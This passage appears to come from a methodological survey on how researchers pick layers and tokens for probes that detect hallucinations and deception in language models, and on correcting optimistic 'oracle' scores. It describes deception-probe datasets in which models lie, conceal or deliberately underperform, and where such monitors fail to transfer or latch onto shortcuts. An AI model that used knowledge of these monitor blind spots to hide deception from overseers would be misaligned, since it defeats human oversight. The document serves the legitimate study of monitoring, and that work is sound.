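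Lee and colleagues ran a control with random labels, and the probes scored 0.500. But if they shuffled the labels separately for every example, as seems likely, no probe could have predicted the test labels, however much it had memorized. Such a control can reveal a leak between the training and test data, but it can't measure how easily a probe memorizes. They also checked whether the probes were just detecting answer length. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.511 to 0.610, so it can't account for scores above 0.95.

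Changing the hidden states gives more direct evidence about whether the model uses what a probe finds. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues shifted Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states at layer 18 along the direction that separates true from false answers. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA differed by 0.058 between the strongest opposite shifts. Shifts along ten random directions had no consistent effect. The experiment covered one model and one dataset. Because it changed only one layer, it doesn't show whether the model uses the extra information that a detector gains by combining several layers.

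## Choosing the position when test data differ from training data

A validation set is a good guide to the best position only if its examples resemble the answers the probe will later classify, and often they don't. For example, a researcher may train a probe on short true and false statements, then use it to detect when a model is hiding what it can do. The labelled statements come from the source distribution, and the model's answers come from the target distribution.

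### Why more validation data doesn't help

Each trained probe now has two true scores, A_source(p) and A_target(p). The researcher picks the position p_source with the highest score on source data, but the selection regret is the highest A_target(p) in the grid minus A_target(p_source).

Suppose the true scores are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Position | Source AUROC | Target AUROC |
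|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Layer 20 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Layer 24 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

With unlimited source validation data, the researcher would always pick layer 16 and lose 0.12 on the target. More validation data would shrink the regret toward zero if the source and target were the same, but here it makes the researcher more likely to pick the wrong layer.

An oracle that selects on target answers would score about 0.74, so at least one of the trained probes transfers fairly well. Without target labels, the researcher could select a probe on validation data and score 0.62. A large gap between the two scores means that a useful probe exists but selection on the source data misses it. If both scores are low, none of the trained probes transfers well.

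Even then, the hidden states may still contain the information, because every probe in the grid learned from source data. Training a new probe on target answers would test this. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) makes a similar distinction for image classifiers, listing "test set inseparability" and "classifier non-invariance" as separate causes of failure.

### A precedent from image classification

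Researchers in domain generalization try to train classifiers that work on kinds of data they have never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared 14 training algorithms on seven image datasets, each made up of several domains. One dataset, for instance, contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. For each algorithm and hidden domain, they trained models with 20 random hyperparameter settings and chose among them in three ways:

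1. Training-domain validation sets aside part of every training domain, pools these parts, and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pool.
2. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains several models with the same settings, each without one of the training domains, and averages their accuracy on the domains they missed. It then retrains the best settings on all the training domains.
3. Test-domain validation, which they call the oracle, picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the hidden domain.

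Many earlier papers didn't explain how they chose hyperparameters, so they might have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that an algorithm without a selection method is incomplete. They accepted oracle results as a way to study such algorithms, provided that researchers label them as such, don't compare them with baselines tuned without an oracle, and limit access to the test domain. With unlimited access, a researcher could train on the test domain.

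Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz set their own limit at one test-domain query per hyperparameter setting, using only the final version of each model, so the researcher couldn't use the test domain to decide when to stop training. They tried limiting the number of test-domain examples instead, but the results varied too much. In the first version of their paper, they also suggested adding random noise to each accuracy before the researcher sees it. Even with the limit on queries, they didn't consider the oracle a valid way to benchmark algorithms.

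This search is much more limited than most oracle searches in probing. Searching the 960-entry grid from the earlier example would take 48 times as many queries as they allowed.

They also scored their oracle on data not used for selection, unlike a test-selected oracle. They split each domain 80/20, selected on the smaller part, and evaluated on the larger. They note that the result could still be optimistic, because selection used the test distribution, or pessimistic, because it considered only 20 settings.

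With ordinary training on the pooled domains, oracle selection gave accuracy 2.3 percentage points higher than training-domain validation did. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz interpret this gap as room for better selection methods. They selected and scored on separate examples, so the gap estimates regret without the upward bias that comes from using the same examples for both. By comparison, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point under the same selection method.

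Training-domain validation also did better than leave-one-domain-out validation, even though leaving a domain out imitates a shift to new data. One possible reason is that leave-one-domain-out validation trains each model on one domain fewer and averages results over only a few domains. Both methods are worth testing again on probes, which are much simpler than the image networks in this study.

### Choosing the prompt for a deception probe

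For some deception probes, the training prompt matters more than the layer or token. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of examples that contain the same factual statement but different system prompts, one asking the model to be honest and the other asking it to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell which prompt the model received. For most experiments, they left out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe couldn't learn whether the statement was true instead.

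Researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of prompts, statements, layers and token rules, and measured how much of the variance in AUC each factor explained. They then repeated this on a larger model.

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token rule | 0.6% | 0.3% |

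The choice of layer can still matter, even though it accounts for a small share of the variance. The Gemma experiment included only layers 20, 25 and 31, so it couldn't show how much performance would drop at a very early layer. Variance is also a squared quantity, which makes small effects look smaller. On Gemma, the typical effect of the layer on AUC was about a fifth of the prompt's effect.

Natarajan and colleagues also report an oracle that chooses the prompt. They wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and overt lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of the model's own honest and deceptive answers. For each dataset, they reported the probe that scored highest on it and called this a post-hoc oracle.

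| Probe | Average AUC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.689 |
| One prompt for all datasets, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type prompt for each dataset, chosen on test data | 0.797 |

Part of the 0.076 gap between the last two rows is not regret, because only the oracle can choose a separate prompt for each dataset. The two probes may also come from different sets of prompts, since Natarajan and colleagues say they chose the validation-selected probe "without using taxonomy" (the 16 types). However, the validation data were 50 answers from each of three of the ten test datasets, so they used some target labels to choose this probe too.

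Luck probably also accounts for part of the gap. Several of the datasets have about 200 answers, which gives a standard error of about 0.036 at an AUC of 0.70. If all 16 probes were equally good, the highest score among them would be 0.020 too high on average if their errors had a correlation of 0.9, and 0.045 too high if the correlation were 0.5.

Natarajan and colleagues checked how stable the choice was by splitting each dataset in half, choosing the best probe on one half and ranking the probes again on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance, and was in the top three in 67%. So the choice reflects real differences between prompts, but the best probe on one half was often not the best on the other.

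Some gains are much more reliable than others. In one dataset, the model lies about facts it knows, and the AUC rose from 0.374 with the default prompt to 0.697 with the oracle's choice. The same probe was selected in nine of the ten random splits. In a related dataset where the model repeats such a lie when asked again, the AUC rose from 0.565 to 0.727, but the probes ranked quite differently on the two halves, with a rank correlation of only 0.20.

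#### Could anyone have found the right prompt?

Natarajan and colleagues argue that a user who knows which type of deception to expect could pick a suitable prompt in advance. Some of the oracle's choices do match the type of deception. A prompt about dishonesty under pressure worked best when the model faced pressure to lie, and prompts about concealment worked best when the model deliberately did badly on a test. But such matches are easier to explain after seeing the scores than to predict.

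They tested the idea more directly by generating a new dataset for each of the 16 types. The matching probe ranked in the top three for eight types, compared with three expected by chance, and it beat the default probe for 12. This shows that knowing the type of deception helps, but a user might not reach the full 0.797, because the matching probe fell outside the top three for the other eight types and the new datasets also used prompts that asked for the named type of deception.

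The oracle's 0.797 is also far below what a probe achieves when trained on target data. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The hidden states there therefore contained enough information to separate the two classes almost perfectly. The probes trained on simple facts used only part of this information, or something else that overlapped with it.

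### Choosing a layer by how well probes transfer

When the test distribution is unknown, researchers can choose the layer whose probes transfer best between several known datasets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* does this with five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. For Llama-3.3-70B, the paper tried every fifth layer, training probes on one type and testing them on the others. It kept the five layers with the highest average AUROC before tuning the other probe settings.

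The paper tunes the probe for transfer between the five types and then reports transfer between the same five types, without describing a separate set of statements for tuning, so the reported scores are partly oracle scores. The inflation is probably small, because the search covered few layers and averaged over many pairs of datasets with at least about 1,200 statements each. Some of the transfer scores are also close to perfect, such as 0.99 from definitional to empirical truths.

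The paper's main negative result comes from data it didn't use for tuning. Probes trained on the five types scored only about 0.55 on two other kinds of lying. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt tells the model to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against what the user expects and counts as a lie. Selection can't have inflated these scores, but it may have lowered them, because the best layer for the five types may not be the best for these lies.

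The main problem was probably the training data rather than the layer, though, because a single probe trained on all the datasets together scored well on all of them using the same layer. An oracle that searched only over probes trained on the five types would not have revealed this, however many layers and tokens it tried.

### When every layer looks perfect on the source data

Source validation is least useful for choosing a layer when all the layers score about the same. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes at every layer of four Gemma 3 models to distinguish answers to factual questions under an honest system prompt from answers under a prompt that asks for false ones. AUROC passed 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers and stayed above 0.996 beyond 30% of the model's depth. When Kumar resampled the data, the 95% interval for the best layer in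 the largest model ran from layer 9 to layer 61, out of 62.

Layers that look equally good on the source data can perform differently on the target data. Kumar tested the probes on answers in eight unusual styles, such as pirate talk and poetry. For the largest model, a probe at layer 27 averaged 0.485, which is no better than guessing. In a second experiment with the same eight styles, a probe that also hadn't seen them in training averaged 0.918 at layer 34. Kumar attributes the difference to the change of layer. If that is right, choosing the wrong layer lowered the average by 0.43, and the source scores didn't show that this would happen.

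This explanation is open to some doubt because the average for the 4-billion-parameter model also rose between the two experiments, from 0.759 to 0.910, and Kumar doesn't mention a change of layer for that model. Something else may have differed between the experiments. Testing both layers on the same answers would settle the question.

More varied training data also helped. When Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training set, the average on the other four rose from 0.921 to 0.983 at layer 34 of the largest model.

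#### Does the target's best layer help?

Probes also failed to transfer between factual questions, role-play, and answers that contradict the model's own beliefs. To test whether the choice of layer caused this, Kumar retrained the source probe at the layer that was best for the target dataset. The average AUROC fell by 0.048 for the 12-billion-parameter model and by 0.028 for the 27-billion-parameter model, so Kumar concludes that the choice of layer wasn't the cause.

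This test is weaker than a search over all layers. Kumar defines the target's best layer as the one where a probe trained on the target does best, but a probe trained on other data might transfer better at a different layer. Since probes trained on the target score near 1.0 at many layers, which layer ranks first may be mostly chance. A transfer oracle would score the source-trained probe from every layer on the target and report the highest result.

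The paper's figures also need checking. The retraining test starts from averages of 0.711 and 0.602 for the two models, but the scores in the main transfer table average 0.575 and 0.418 for what should be the same comparison.

#### Probes that get the answer backwards

Some transferred probes score well below 0.5. For the largest model, Kumar's factual-question probe scored 0.147 on answers that contradict the model's beliefs, so it usually gave the honest answers higher deception scores. If an oracle search is also allowed to reverse a probe's scores, this result becomes 0.853 and looks like good transfer.

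The reversed probe contains information about the target, but someone without target labels wouldn't know to reverse it. Allowing reversals also doubles the number of options and raises the expected score of a probe that performs at chance. Researchers should therefore fix the direction of each probe on source data, or state that their oracle selection includes the direction.

### Shortcuts that an oracle search can pick up

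An oracle search selects a position only by how well the probe's scores match the test labels. If the test set contains a shortcut, meaning another feature that happens to correlate with the label, the search can just as easily select a position where the probe detects the shortcut as one where it detects the intended property.

Kumar's dataset has a shortcut of this kind, because all the deceptive answers come from one type of system prompt and all the honest answers from another. A probe could score well by recognizing the prompt. Kumar suspected this because the early layers scored so well, and excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one.

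That exclusion doesn't remove the shortcut, since later layers can also carry information about the prompt. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers, depending on the model, still contained the correct answer. At the chosen layer of the largest model, the probe's AUROC was 1.000 for successful lies and 0.998 for these failed ones. The probe was apparently detecting that the model had been told to lie, whether or not it succeeded. Such a probe might help detect an intention to deceive, but it can't be used to determine whether an answer is false.

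#### A task that gives away the label

The shortcut can also be the type of task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines RAGTruth, a dataset for detecting claims that the supplied documents don't support. It combines question answering, summarization and describing businesses from structured data in JSON format. For Llama-2 7B, people marked 86% of the business descriptions as containing unsupported claims, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

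Dubanowska and colleagues built a classifier that ignores the answer and predicts an unsupported claim whenever the task is to describe a business from JSON data. It reached an AUC of 0.712 on the test set. ReDeEP, a more elaborate detector that uses the model's attention and internal processing, reached 0.733. A linear probe at the last token of the last layer identified this task perfectly, so the shortcut is easy to read from hidden states.

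The score of 0.712 follows from how the labels are distributed. Their precision figures imply that about 54% of the test answers with unsupported claims are business descriptions, compared with 12% of the other answers. For a classifier that only says yes or no,

AUC = (1 + share of positives flagged − share of negatives flagged) / 2

which gives (1 + 0.54 − 0.12) / 2, or about 0.71.

Suppose a probe at one position detects only the task, while a probe at another detects whether the answer is supported, with an AUC of 0.68 both within each task and on all the answers together. The oracle would pick the first position because its AUC on all the answers is higher, at 0.712, even though it would be 0.50 within any single task. A larger test set wouldn't help, because the shortcut is a real pattern in the data rather than an accident of sampling. Choosing the position on source validation data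 would lead to the same mistake if those data contained the same mix of tasks.

The published results show a similar drop within tasks. A logistic probe scored 0.795 on the combined dataset but only 0.638 to 0.690 on the separate tasks. ReDeEP fell from 0.732 to between 0.395 and 0.636. The probes still did better than chance within each task, so they were detecting more than which task an example came from, but the combined scores made them look considerably better.

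#### What happens on a new dataset

Dubanowska and colleagues then tested the logistic probe on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. At the layer that did best on RAGTruth, the probe scored 0.514. This is strong evidence that the layer chosen on RAGTruth doesn't give a useful detector for SQuAD. The comparison didn't search for the best layer on SQuAD, so another layer might do better.

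The two datasets also define the label differently. In RAGTruth, people marked the unsupported claims, whereas for SQuAD, a larger language model compared each answer with a reference. Some of the drop may therefore come from a change in what the detector has to find.

Dubanowska and colleagues tested ReDeEP, which has settings to tune but isn't a trained probe, with settings tuned on the target dataset and with settings tuned on a different one. With Llama-3 8B, it scored 0.622 on the Dolly dataset when tuned on Dolly and 0.501 when tuned on RAGTruth. ReDeEP could do somewhat better than guessing on Dolly, but someone who had only RAGTruth to tune on wouldn't have found the settings needed to do so. The loss was much smaller in the other direction, with a score of 0.754 on RAGTruth when tuned on RAGTruth and 0.723 when tuned on Dolly. A single transfer result can therefore be a poor guide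 to how much regret to expect on another target.

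## Ways to estimate and report the ceiling fairly

A researcher with labelled test answers can use some to choose the layer and token and the rest for scoring. Several methods build on this split, while others test for a signal or put an interval around a score. Only one of these methods requires many new probes.

| Method | Question it answers | New probes for 192 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half | How well does a position do if half the test labels choose it? | 0 |
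| Bootstrap correction | How well does a position do if a resample of the test set chooses it? | 0 |
| Nested cross-validation, five folds | How well does the whole procedure of choosing and training do? | 4,806 |
| Permutation test | Does any position do better than guessing? | 0 |
| Conditional interval | How good is the position that won? | 0 |
| Simultaneous interval | Where does the true ceiling lie? | 0 |

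### Splitting the test set in half

The simplest way to avoid the bias, according to Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, is to score the winner on a second set of examples that nobody used for choosing. If labels are scarce, each half of the test set can do both jobs in turn:

1. Divide the test answers at random into halves A and B, with the same share of false answers in each.
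2. Score every trained probe on half A and pick the one with the highest AUROC.
3. Record that probe's AUROC on half B.
4. Swap the halves, repeat steps 2 and 3, and average the two recorded scores.

Here are invented half-scores for the six positions in the earlier example.

| Position | Half A | Half B | All test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, end of question | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Layer 8, end of answer | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
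| Layer 16, end of question | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Layer 16, end of answer | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Layer 24, end of question | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Layer 24, end of answer | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The best choice on half A is layer 24 at the end of the answer, which scores 0.79 on half B. The best choice on half B is layer 16 at the same token, which scores 0.78 on half A. The split-half score is the average of the two, 0.785, compared with 0.83 for the raw oracle. The true ceiling in this example, 0.815, lies between them.

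The order is the same on average for any grid. Let p_A be the position that half A picks. Half B had no influence on that choice, so its score for p_A is an unbiased estimate of p_A's true score, which can't exceed the ceiling:

E[A_B(p_A)] = E[A(p_A)] ≤ true ceiling

The same holds with the halves swapped. Since the raw maximum is on average at or above the ceiling, the two scores bracket it:

average split-half score ≤ true ceiling ≤ average oracle score

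The midpoint of the bracket is not a good estimate of the ceiling in general, because the ceiling can be at or near either end. In the earlier example with 192 equally good positions, 200 answers and independent errors, the oracle averages 0.886 and the split-half score averages 0.80, which equals the ceiling. In the example with one position at 0.80 and the other 191 at 0.70, the oracle averages 0.814. Choosing on a half of 100 answers picks the strong position only about a fifth of the time, so the split-half score averages about 0.72 and the ceiling of 0.80 is near the top of the bracket.

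The bracket also holds only on average, so an unusually hard test set can push both numbers below the ceiling. Averaging the results over 100 random splits removes chance effects of the split, but not of which answers are in the test set.

When the test data differ from the training data, the split-half score also shows roughly what a researcher would gain by labelling 100 target answers and using them to choose the position. If the probe chosen on source data scores 0.62 on the target and the split-half score is 0.73, those labels are probably worth collecting.

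The validation-selected score is a lower bound of the same kind. A study can report both, but reporting only the higher one uses the test set for selection again.

### Bootstrap bias correction

Tsamardinos and colleagues developed a method that in effect repeats this split hundreds of times. It starts from a table with one row for each test answer and one column for each position, filled with the probes' scores. Each round has three steps:

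1. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement. Some rows come up more than once, and about 37% don't come up at all.
2. Find the column with the highest AUROC on the rows drawn.
3. Compute that column's AUROC on the rows that did not come up.

The corrected score is the average over, say, 1,000 rounds. The rows in step 3 never influence the choice in step 2, so this score is also at or below the true ceiling on average. Choosing among 192 positions in every round takes 192,000 AUROC calculations but no training. Tsamardinos and colleagues designed the method for cross-validation, where scores from different folds' probes must be on the same scale before pooling. A single test set avoids that problem because one probe per position scores every answer.

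The method was tested on simulated classifiers, with 20 to 1,000 examples and 50 to 2,000 configurations. The winning configuration's uncorrected score overestimated accuracy in every setting, by up to 0.17. The corrected score tended to be slightly too low. It underestimated accuracy by 0.013 more than nested cross-validation on average, and by 0.034 more with only 20 examples. On nine real datasets, with 610 configurations scored by AUC, the uncorrected score was too high with 100 examples or fewer, while the corrected score had a small bias that varied by dataset.

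A bias correction can make the estimate worse. An earlier method by Tibshirani and Tibshirani estimates the bias by comparing the overall winner with the best configuration in each fold. With many configurations and very small folds, some configuration is almost always perfect on the fold. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that the method can then raise an estimated error rate from 70% to 140%.

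If the test set has several answers to each question, each round should draw whole questions instead of individual answers. Otherwise, different answers to the same question can be used to choose the position and to score it. The bootstrap can draw groups instead of single examples. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a version that draws whole cross-validation folds, although that version is meant to save computation.

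The rounds also show how stable the winner is. If layer 24 wins in 95% of them, it is clearly the best layer on the test set, and the corrected score will be close to the raw one. If 40 positions share the wins, a paper shouldn't draw conclusions from the depth of whichever came first.

### Nested cross-validation

A small study may have no separate test set and may use cross-validation for everything. Choosing a layer by its cross-validation score and reporting that same score gives the kind of result seen in the medical study by Vankadaru and colleagues. Nested cross-validation keeps the two jobs apart with two loops:

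1. Set aside one fold of the data.
2. Run an ordinary cross-validation on the remaining folds to choose the position.
3. Train a probe at that position on all the remaining folds.
4. Score it on the fold set aside.
5. Repeat for every fold and average.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested cross-validation error estimates on artificial gene-expression data with 40 samples and 6,000 features. In one experiment the two classes had identical distributions, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. They used cross-validation to tune one setting of a shrunken centroids classifier. The estimated error rate at the best setting averaged 37.8%, and it was below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets. Nested cross-validation gave an average estimate of 54.2%. In a second experiment, where the classes did differ, nested cross-validation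 gave an estimate of 35.3% for a support vector machine with a true error rate of 32.0%.

Both nested estimates are a little pessimistic. Varma and Simon attribute this to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That could explain the second result but not the first, where there was nothing to learn and more data would not help. A more likely cause is that they left out one sample at a time. Removing a sample from a balanced set leaves its class in the minority, 19 to 20, which biases the classifier toward the wrong answer. Larger folds with the same class balance as the full data avoid this.

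Nested cross-validation estimates the performance of a procedure that chooses a position and then trains a probe there. The chosen position may differ between folds, so the score doesn't describe any one layer. It also doesn't estimate the ceiling, since it includes the regret.

It also takes the most computation. With K folds and C configurations, it trains K²C + K + 1 models, including the final one. For five folds and 192 positions, that is 4,806 probes. Wang and colleagues needed about a second per layer, and at that speed the procedure would take about 80 minutes. It would be impractical for large networks.

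### Testing whether any position carries a signal

A claim that a signal exists at all calls for a test instead of an estimate, and after a search over many positions the usual significance test for a single probe is misleading. Nichols and Holmes explained a suitable alternative for brain imaging in 2002, where researchers search thousands of voxels at once. Applied to probes, it works as follows:

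1. Compute the test AUROC at every position and note the maximum.
2. Shuffle the labels of the test answers, using the same shuffle for all positions.
3. Compute every AUROC again with the shuffled labels and note the new maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a maximum at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Because every position gets the same shuffle, the test accounts for correlation between the probes. Scores from similar layers rise and fall together in the shuffled data, as they do in the real data.

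In the earlier example with 192 independent guessers and 200 answers, a maximum of 0.61 would have a p-value of about 0.5, because about half the shuffles would produce a maximum at least that high. The maximum would have to reach about 0.64 to be significant at the 5% level. If the probes' errors were correlated, the threshold would be lower, and the shuffles would show by how much.

A small p-value means that at least one position does better than guessing. It doesn't show that the winning layer is better than its neighbours, and it gives no corrected score. The test also assumes that any answer could have had any other answer's label, which is doubtful when a dataset has ten answers per question and some questions are much harder than others. Shuffling labels only among answers to the same question solves this problem, but the test then checks only whether a probe can tell true answers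 from false answers to the same question.

If the study chose its position by cross-validation and has no test set, the shuffle has to come before training, and every probe has to be retrained for each shuffle.

### Confidence intervals for the winner

Economists have studied the narrower question of how good the winning option is after several have been compared. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) calls this inference on the winner and defines it as finding a confidence interval for the true mean of the entry with the highest observed value. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, developed intervals and estimates that remain valid conditional on which option won. Andrews and colleagues later illustrated them with job-training programs that researchers select by estimated effect on earnings.

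The method accounts for how the winner was chosen. Suppose the winning position scores 0.83, with a standard error of 0.03 and independent, normal errors. It would not have won with a score below the runner-up's, so the method compares 0.83 only with possible scores above the runner-up's. This gives a median-unbiased estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low. The estimate is about 0.82 if the runner-up scored 0.80, but falls to about 0.775 if the runner-up scored 0.82, because a truly strong position would probably have won by more.

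Such intervals can become very long when the top positions are nearly tied, which is common among neighbouring layers. Andrews and colleagues offer a hybrid that limits the length, for researchers who need the interval to be right only on average over the positions that might have won. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomized experiments, finds the hybrid more stable but reports that its intervals were wider than necessary in simulations.

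The position that scores highest on the test set may not be the best one, so its true score may be below the ceiling. To get an interval for the ceiling, a researcher can widen every position's interval until there is a 95% probability that all of them contain their true scores. The ceiling then lies between the highest lower end and the highest upper end. For 192 independent positions, each interval extends 3.65 standard errors to either side instead of the usual 1.96. At an AUROC of 0.80, that is 0.115 with 200 answers, which is too wide to be much use, but only 0.016 with 10,000.

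### Searches of unequal size

A corrected score can still give one method an unfair advantage if its developers tried more settings. Suppose a new detector and an ordinary probe both have a true AUROC of 0.80. The researchers try 24 settings of the detector on 200 test answers and report the best, but they fix the probe at the last layer in advance. The probe's expected score is 0.80, while the detector's is 0.86 if the errors in the 24 scores are independent and 0.82 if their correlation is 0.9.

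Choosing among the 24 settings on validation data removes this bias, but the comparison is still unequal. Some settings really are better than others, so a method tried with 24 settings usually ends up with a better setting than a method tried with only one. The result then reflects tuning effort as well as the method. The reverse also happens, when a researcher compares an untuned detector with the best of 960 probe settings and concludes that reading several positions doesn't help.

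Giving each method the same number of tries is a reasonable start, but it doesn't equalize training time, because one more probe may take a second to train and one more neural network an hour. Researchers can instead report how the test score rises with the number of tries. For each number k, they draw k settings at random, pick the best on validation data, record its test score, and average over many draws. If the new detector leads at every k, its lead doesn't depend on a longer search.

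#### The rerun of ACT-ViT

A good example of a stated protocol comes from Dardini and Calegari (2026), in *ACTMAP*. Their detector, ActMap, summarizes the hidden states of all layers and answer tokens in a fixed array of about 49,000 numbers, which a small vision transformer then reads. They compared it with ACT-ViT, the image-like detector. For each combination of language model and dataset, they did the following:

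1. They trained all 24 configurations that ACT-ViT's developers had searched, which vary the network's width, depth, weight decay and patch size.
2. They chose the configuration with the highest validation AUROC, using one random seed.
3. They retrained that configuration with two more seeds.
4. They evaluated each of the three resulting detectors on the test set and averaged the scores.

The ActMap paper states that the test split was not used for training or selection. ActMap used one configuration for all 12 combinations, while ACT-ViT's was chosen from 24. The average AUROC was 0.825 for ActMap and 0.823 for ACT-ViT, and ActMap was ahead in seven of the 12 combinations. The unequal search favours ACT-ViT, so extra tuning of the final classifier can't explain why ActMap performed comparably. The protocol needed a lot of compute for the summarization task, where training the chosen ACT-ViT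 configuration with three seeds took about three GPU-hours per language model, not counting the search.

Dardini and Calegari also had to make choices in designing ActMap's array, such as which 12 statistics to keep, and they say they fixed these before the final evaluation. Some indirect evidence suggests they didn't pick the classifier by its test score. They kept the vision transformer for the main results, although a simpler network scored slightly higher in a later comparison on one dataset (0.892 versus 0.886).

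The comparison of ActMap with a single hidden state is much less demanding. On the same dataset, the average of the last layer's hidden states scored 0.754, which was 0.13 below the full array. But this baseline used one fixed layer and one fixed way of combining tokens. A version of ActMap that used all layers but only the end of the answer scored 0.879. Much of the 0.13 may therefore come from a poor choice of position, and a search over single layers and tokens would show how much.

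### Splitting by question or by answer

All the methods so far assume that the test answers are new in the relevant respect. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) shows how badly an evaluation can go wrong when they aren't. Its detector, LOTUS, summarizes the hidden states of nine layers over the whole answer, compresses the result to 896 numbers and classifies it with a random forest.

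They generated ten answers to each question and split the data in two ways. The question-level split puts all ten answers on the same side. The answer-level split assigns each answer separately, with 75% going to training. A question then appears on both sides unless all ten of its answers happen to land together, so the chance of an overlap is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.944

In the actual data, 92.6% to 95.7% of the questions overlapped. The answers, labels and training procedure stayed the same. The table gives the test AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. HARP, another detector, reads the last layer.

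| Dataset | LOTUS, by question | LOTUS, by answer | ACT-ViT, by question | ACT-ViT, by answer | HARP, by question | HARP, by answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.793 | 0.911 | 0.791 | 0.829 | 0.677 | 0.810 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.878 | 0.940 | 0.854 | 0.876 | 0.775 | 0.852 |
| TriviaQA | 0.917 | 0.941 | 0.928 | 0.936 | 0.888 | 0.925 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 0.879 | 0.947 | 0.828 | 0.868 | 0.799 | 0.918 |

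Splitting by answer rather than by question raised every score, by 0.008 to 0.133. The average gain was 0.027 for ACT-ViT, 0.068 for LOTUS and 0.091 for HARP. On TriviaQA, ACT-ViT was ahead when the split was by question, and LOTUS was ahead when it was by answer. The released code for HARP splits by answer, so comparing its published scores with question-level scores from another paper would underestimate the other method.

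A language model that gets a question wrong once often gets it wrong again, so a detector can do well by recognizing the question and using the labels of its other answers. The effect is probably smaller for LayerMix, even if its folds also split answers to the same question between training and test data. Each of its questions came with a mix of ready-made true and false answers, so recognizing the question is less useful for predicting the label.

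Correcting for selection doesn't remove this leak. Both halves of the test set contain questions from the training set, and so does every bootstrap resample. The probes score higher on these questions, so the true ceiling is higher, and a larger test set would only make the estimate of it more precise. A search over positions might also favour layers where the question is easiest to recognize. Nested cross-validation has the same problem if its folds are split by answer instead of by question.

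An answer-level split is appropriate when users keep asking the same questions and the operator has labelled earlier answers to them. For new questions, the data has to be split by question.

Even then, a detector can score well by identifying which questions are hard. Sharma and colleagues therefore also report a within-question AUROC, which compares false answers only with true answers to the same question. A detector that gives all ten answers to each question the same score gets 0.5. On TruthfulQA with Qwen, HARP scored 0.678 on this measure, down from 0.775, and LOTUS scored 0.821, down from 0.878, so HARP relied more on differences between questions.

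Sharma and colleagues tuned the rival method less thoroughly. They ran ACT-ViT in one configuration, without the 24-way search, so tuning it could remove some of LOTUS's lead in the question-level results. LOTUS also had one fixed setting, which wasn't the best available for Llama. Reading layers 3 to 11 instead of 15 to 23 would have raised its AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.894 to 0.916. But if they had reported the best window for each model, the results would have been oracle upper bounds.

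### When the raw oracle is worth printing

Researchers have good reasons to keep the raw oracle. It requires no extra experiments once a study has scored every position, and many papers already print the heat map that contains it. It is also much harder for a new method to beat than a last-layer probe.

These arguments work best when the new detector wins. When it loses, or when a paper uses the oracle to estimate how much signal the model contains, the oracle score is informative only if choosing the best setting on the test set inflates it little. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict chemical properties, notes that selection bias may be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models. For probes, a comparable case would be a search over five or six layers with thousands of test answers, not one over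 960 settings with 200 answers.

Comparing the split-half score with the oracle shows how much it matters that the layer and token were chosen using test labels. If the split-half score is 0.845 and the oracle is 0.850, the effect can't be large, and a paper can report either score. If they are 0.785 and 0.83, as in the six-position example, a paper that reports only the oracle omits a difference larger than many published improvements.

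The split must also be free of leaks, and the new detector's developers must not have used the test labels to tune it.

### What a results table should state

Each score should appear with the number of settings tried and the data used to choose among them. Here is the six-position example in that format, with an invented new detector added.

| Method | Settings tried | Data used to choose | Test AUROC |
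|---|---|---|---|
| Single-position probe | 6 | 200 validation answers | 0.800 |
| Single-position probe, split-half | 6 | Half the test set at a time | 0.785 |
| Single-position probe, oracle | 6 | All 200 test answers | 0.830 |
| New detector | 6 | 200 validation answers | 0.840 |

The fair comparison is between the first and last rows, because both methods had six tries and neither used the test labels. The new detector leads by 0.04. It also beats the oracle by 0.01, a stricter comparison, but on 200 answers such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

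The caption or the text beside the table should give:

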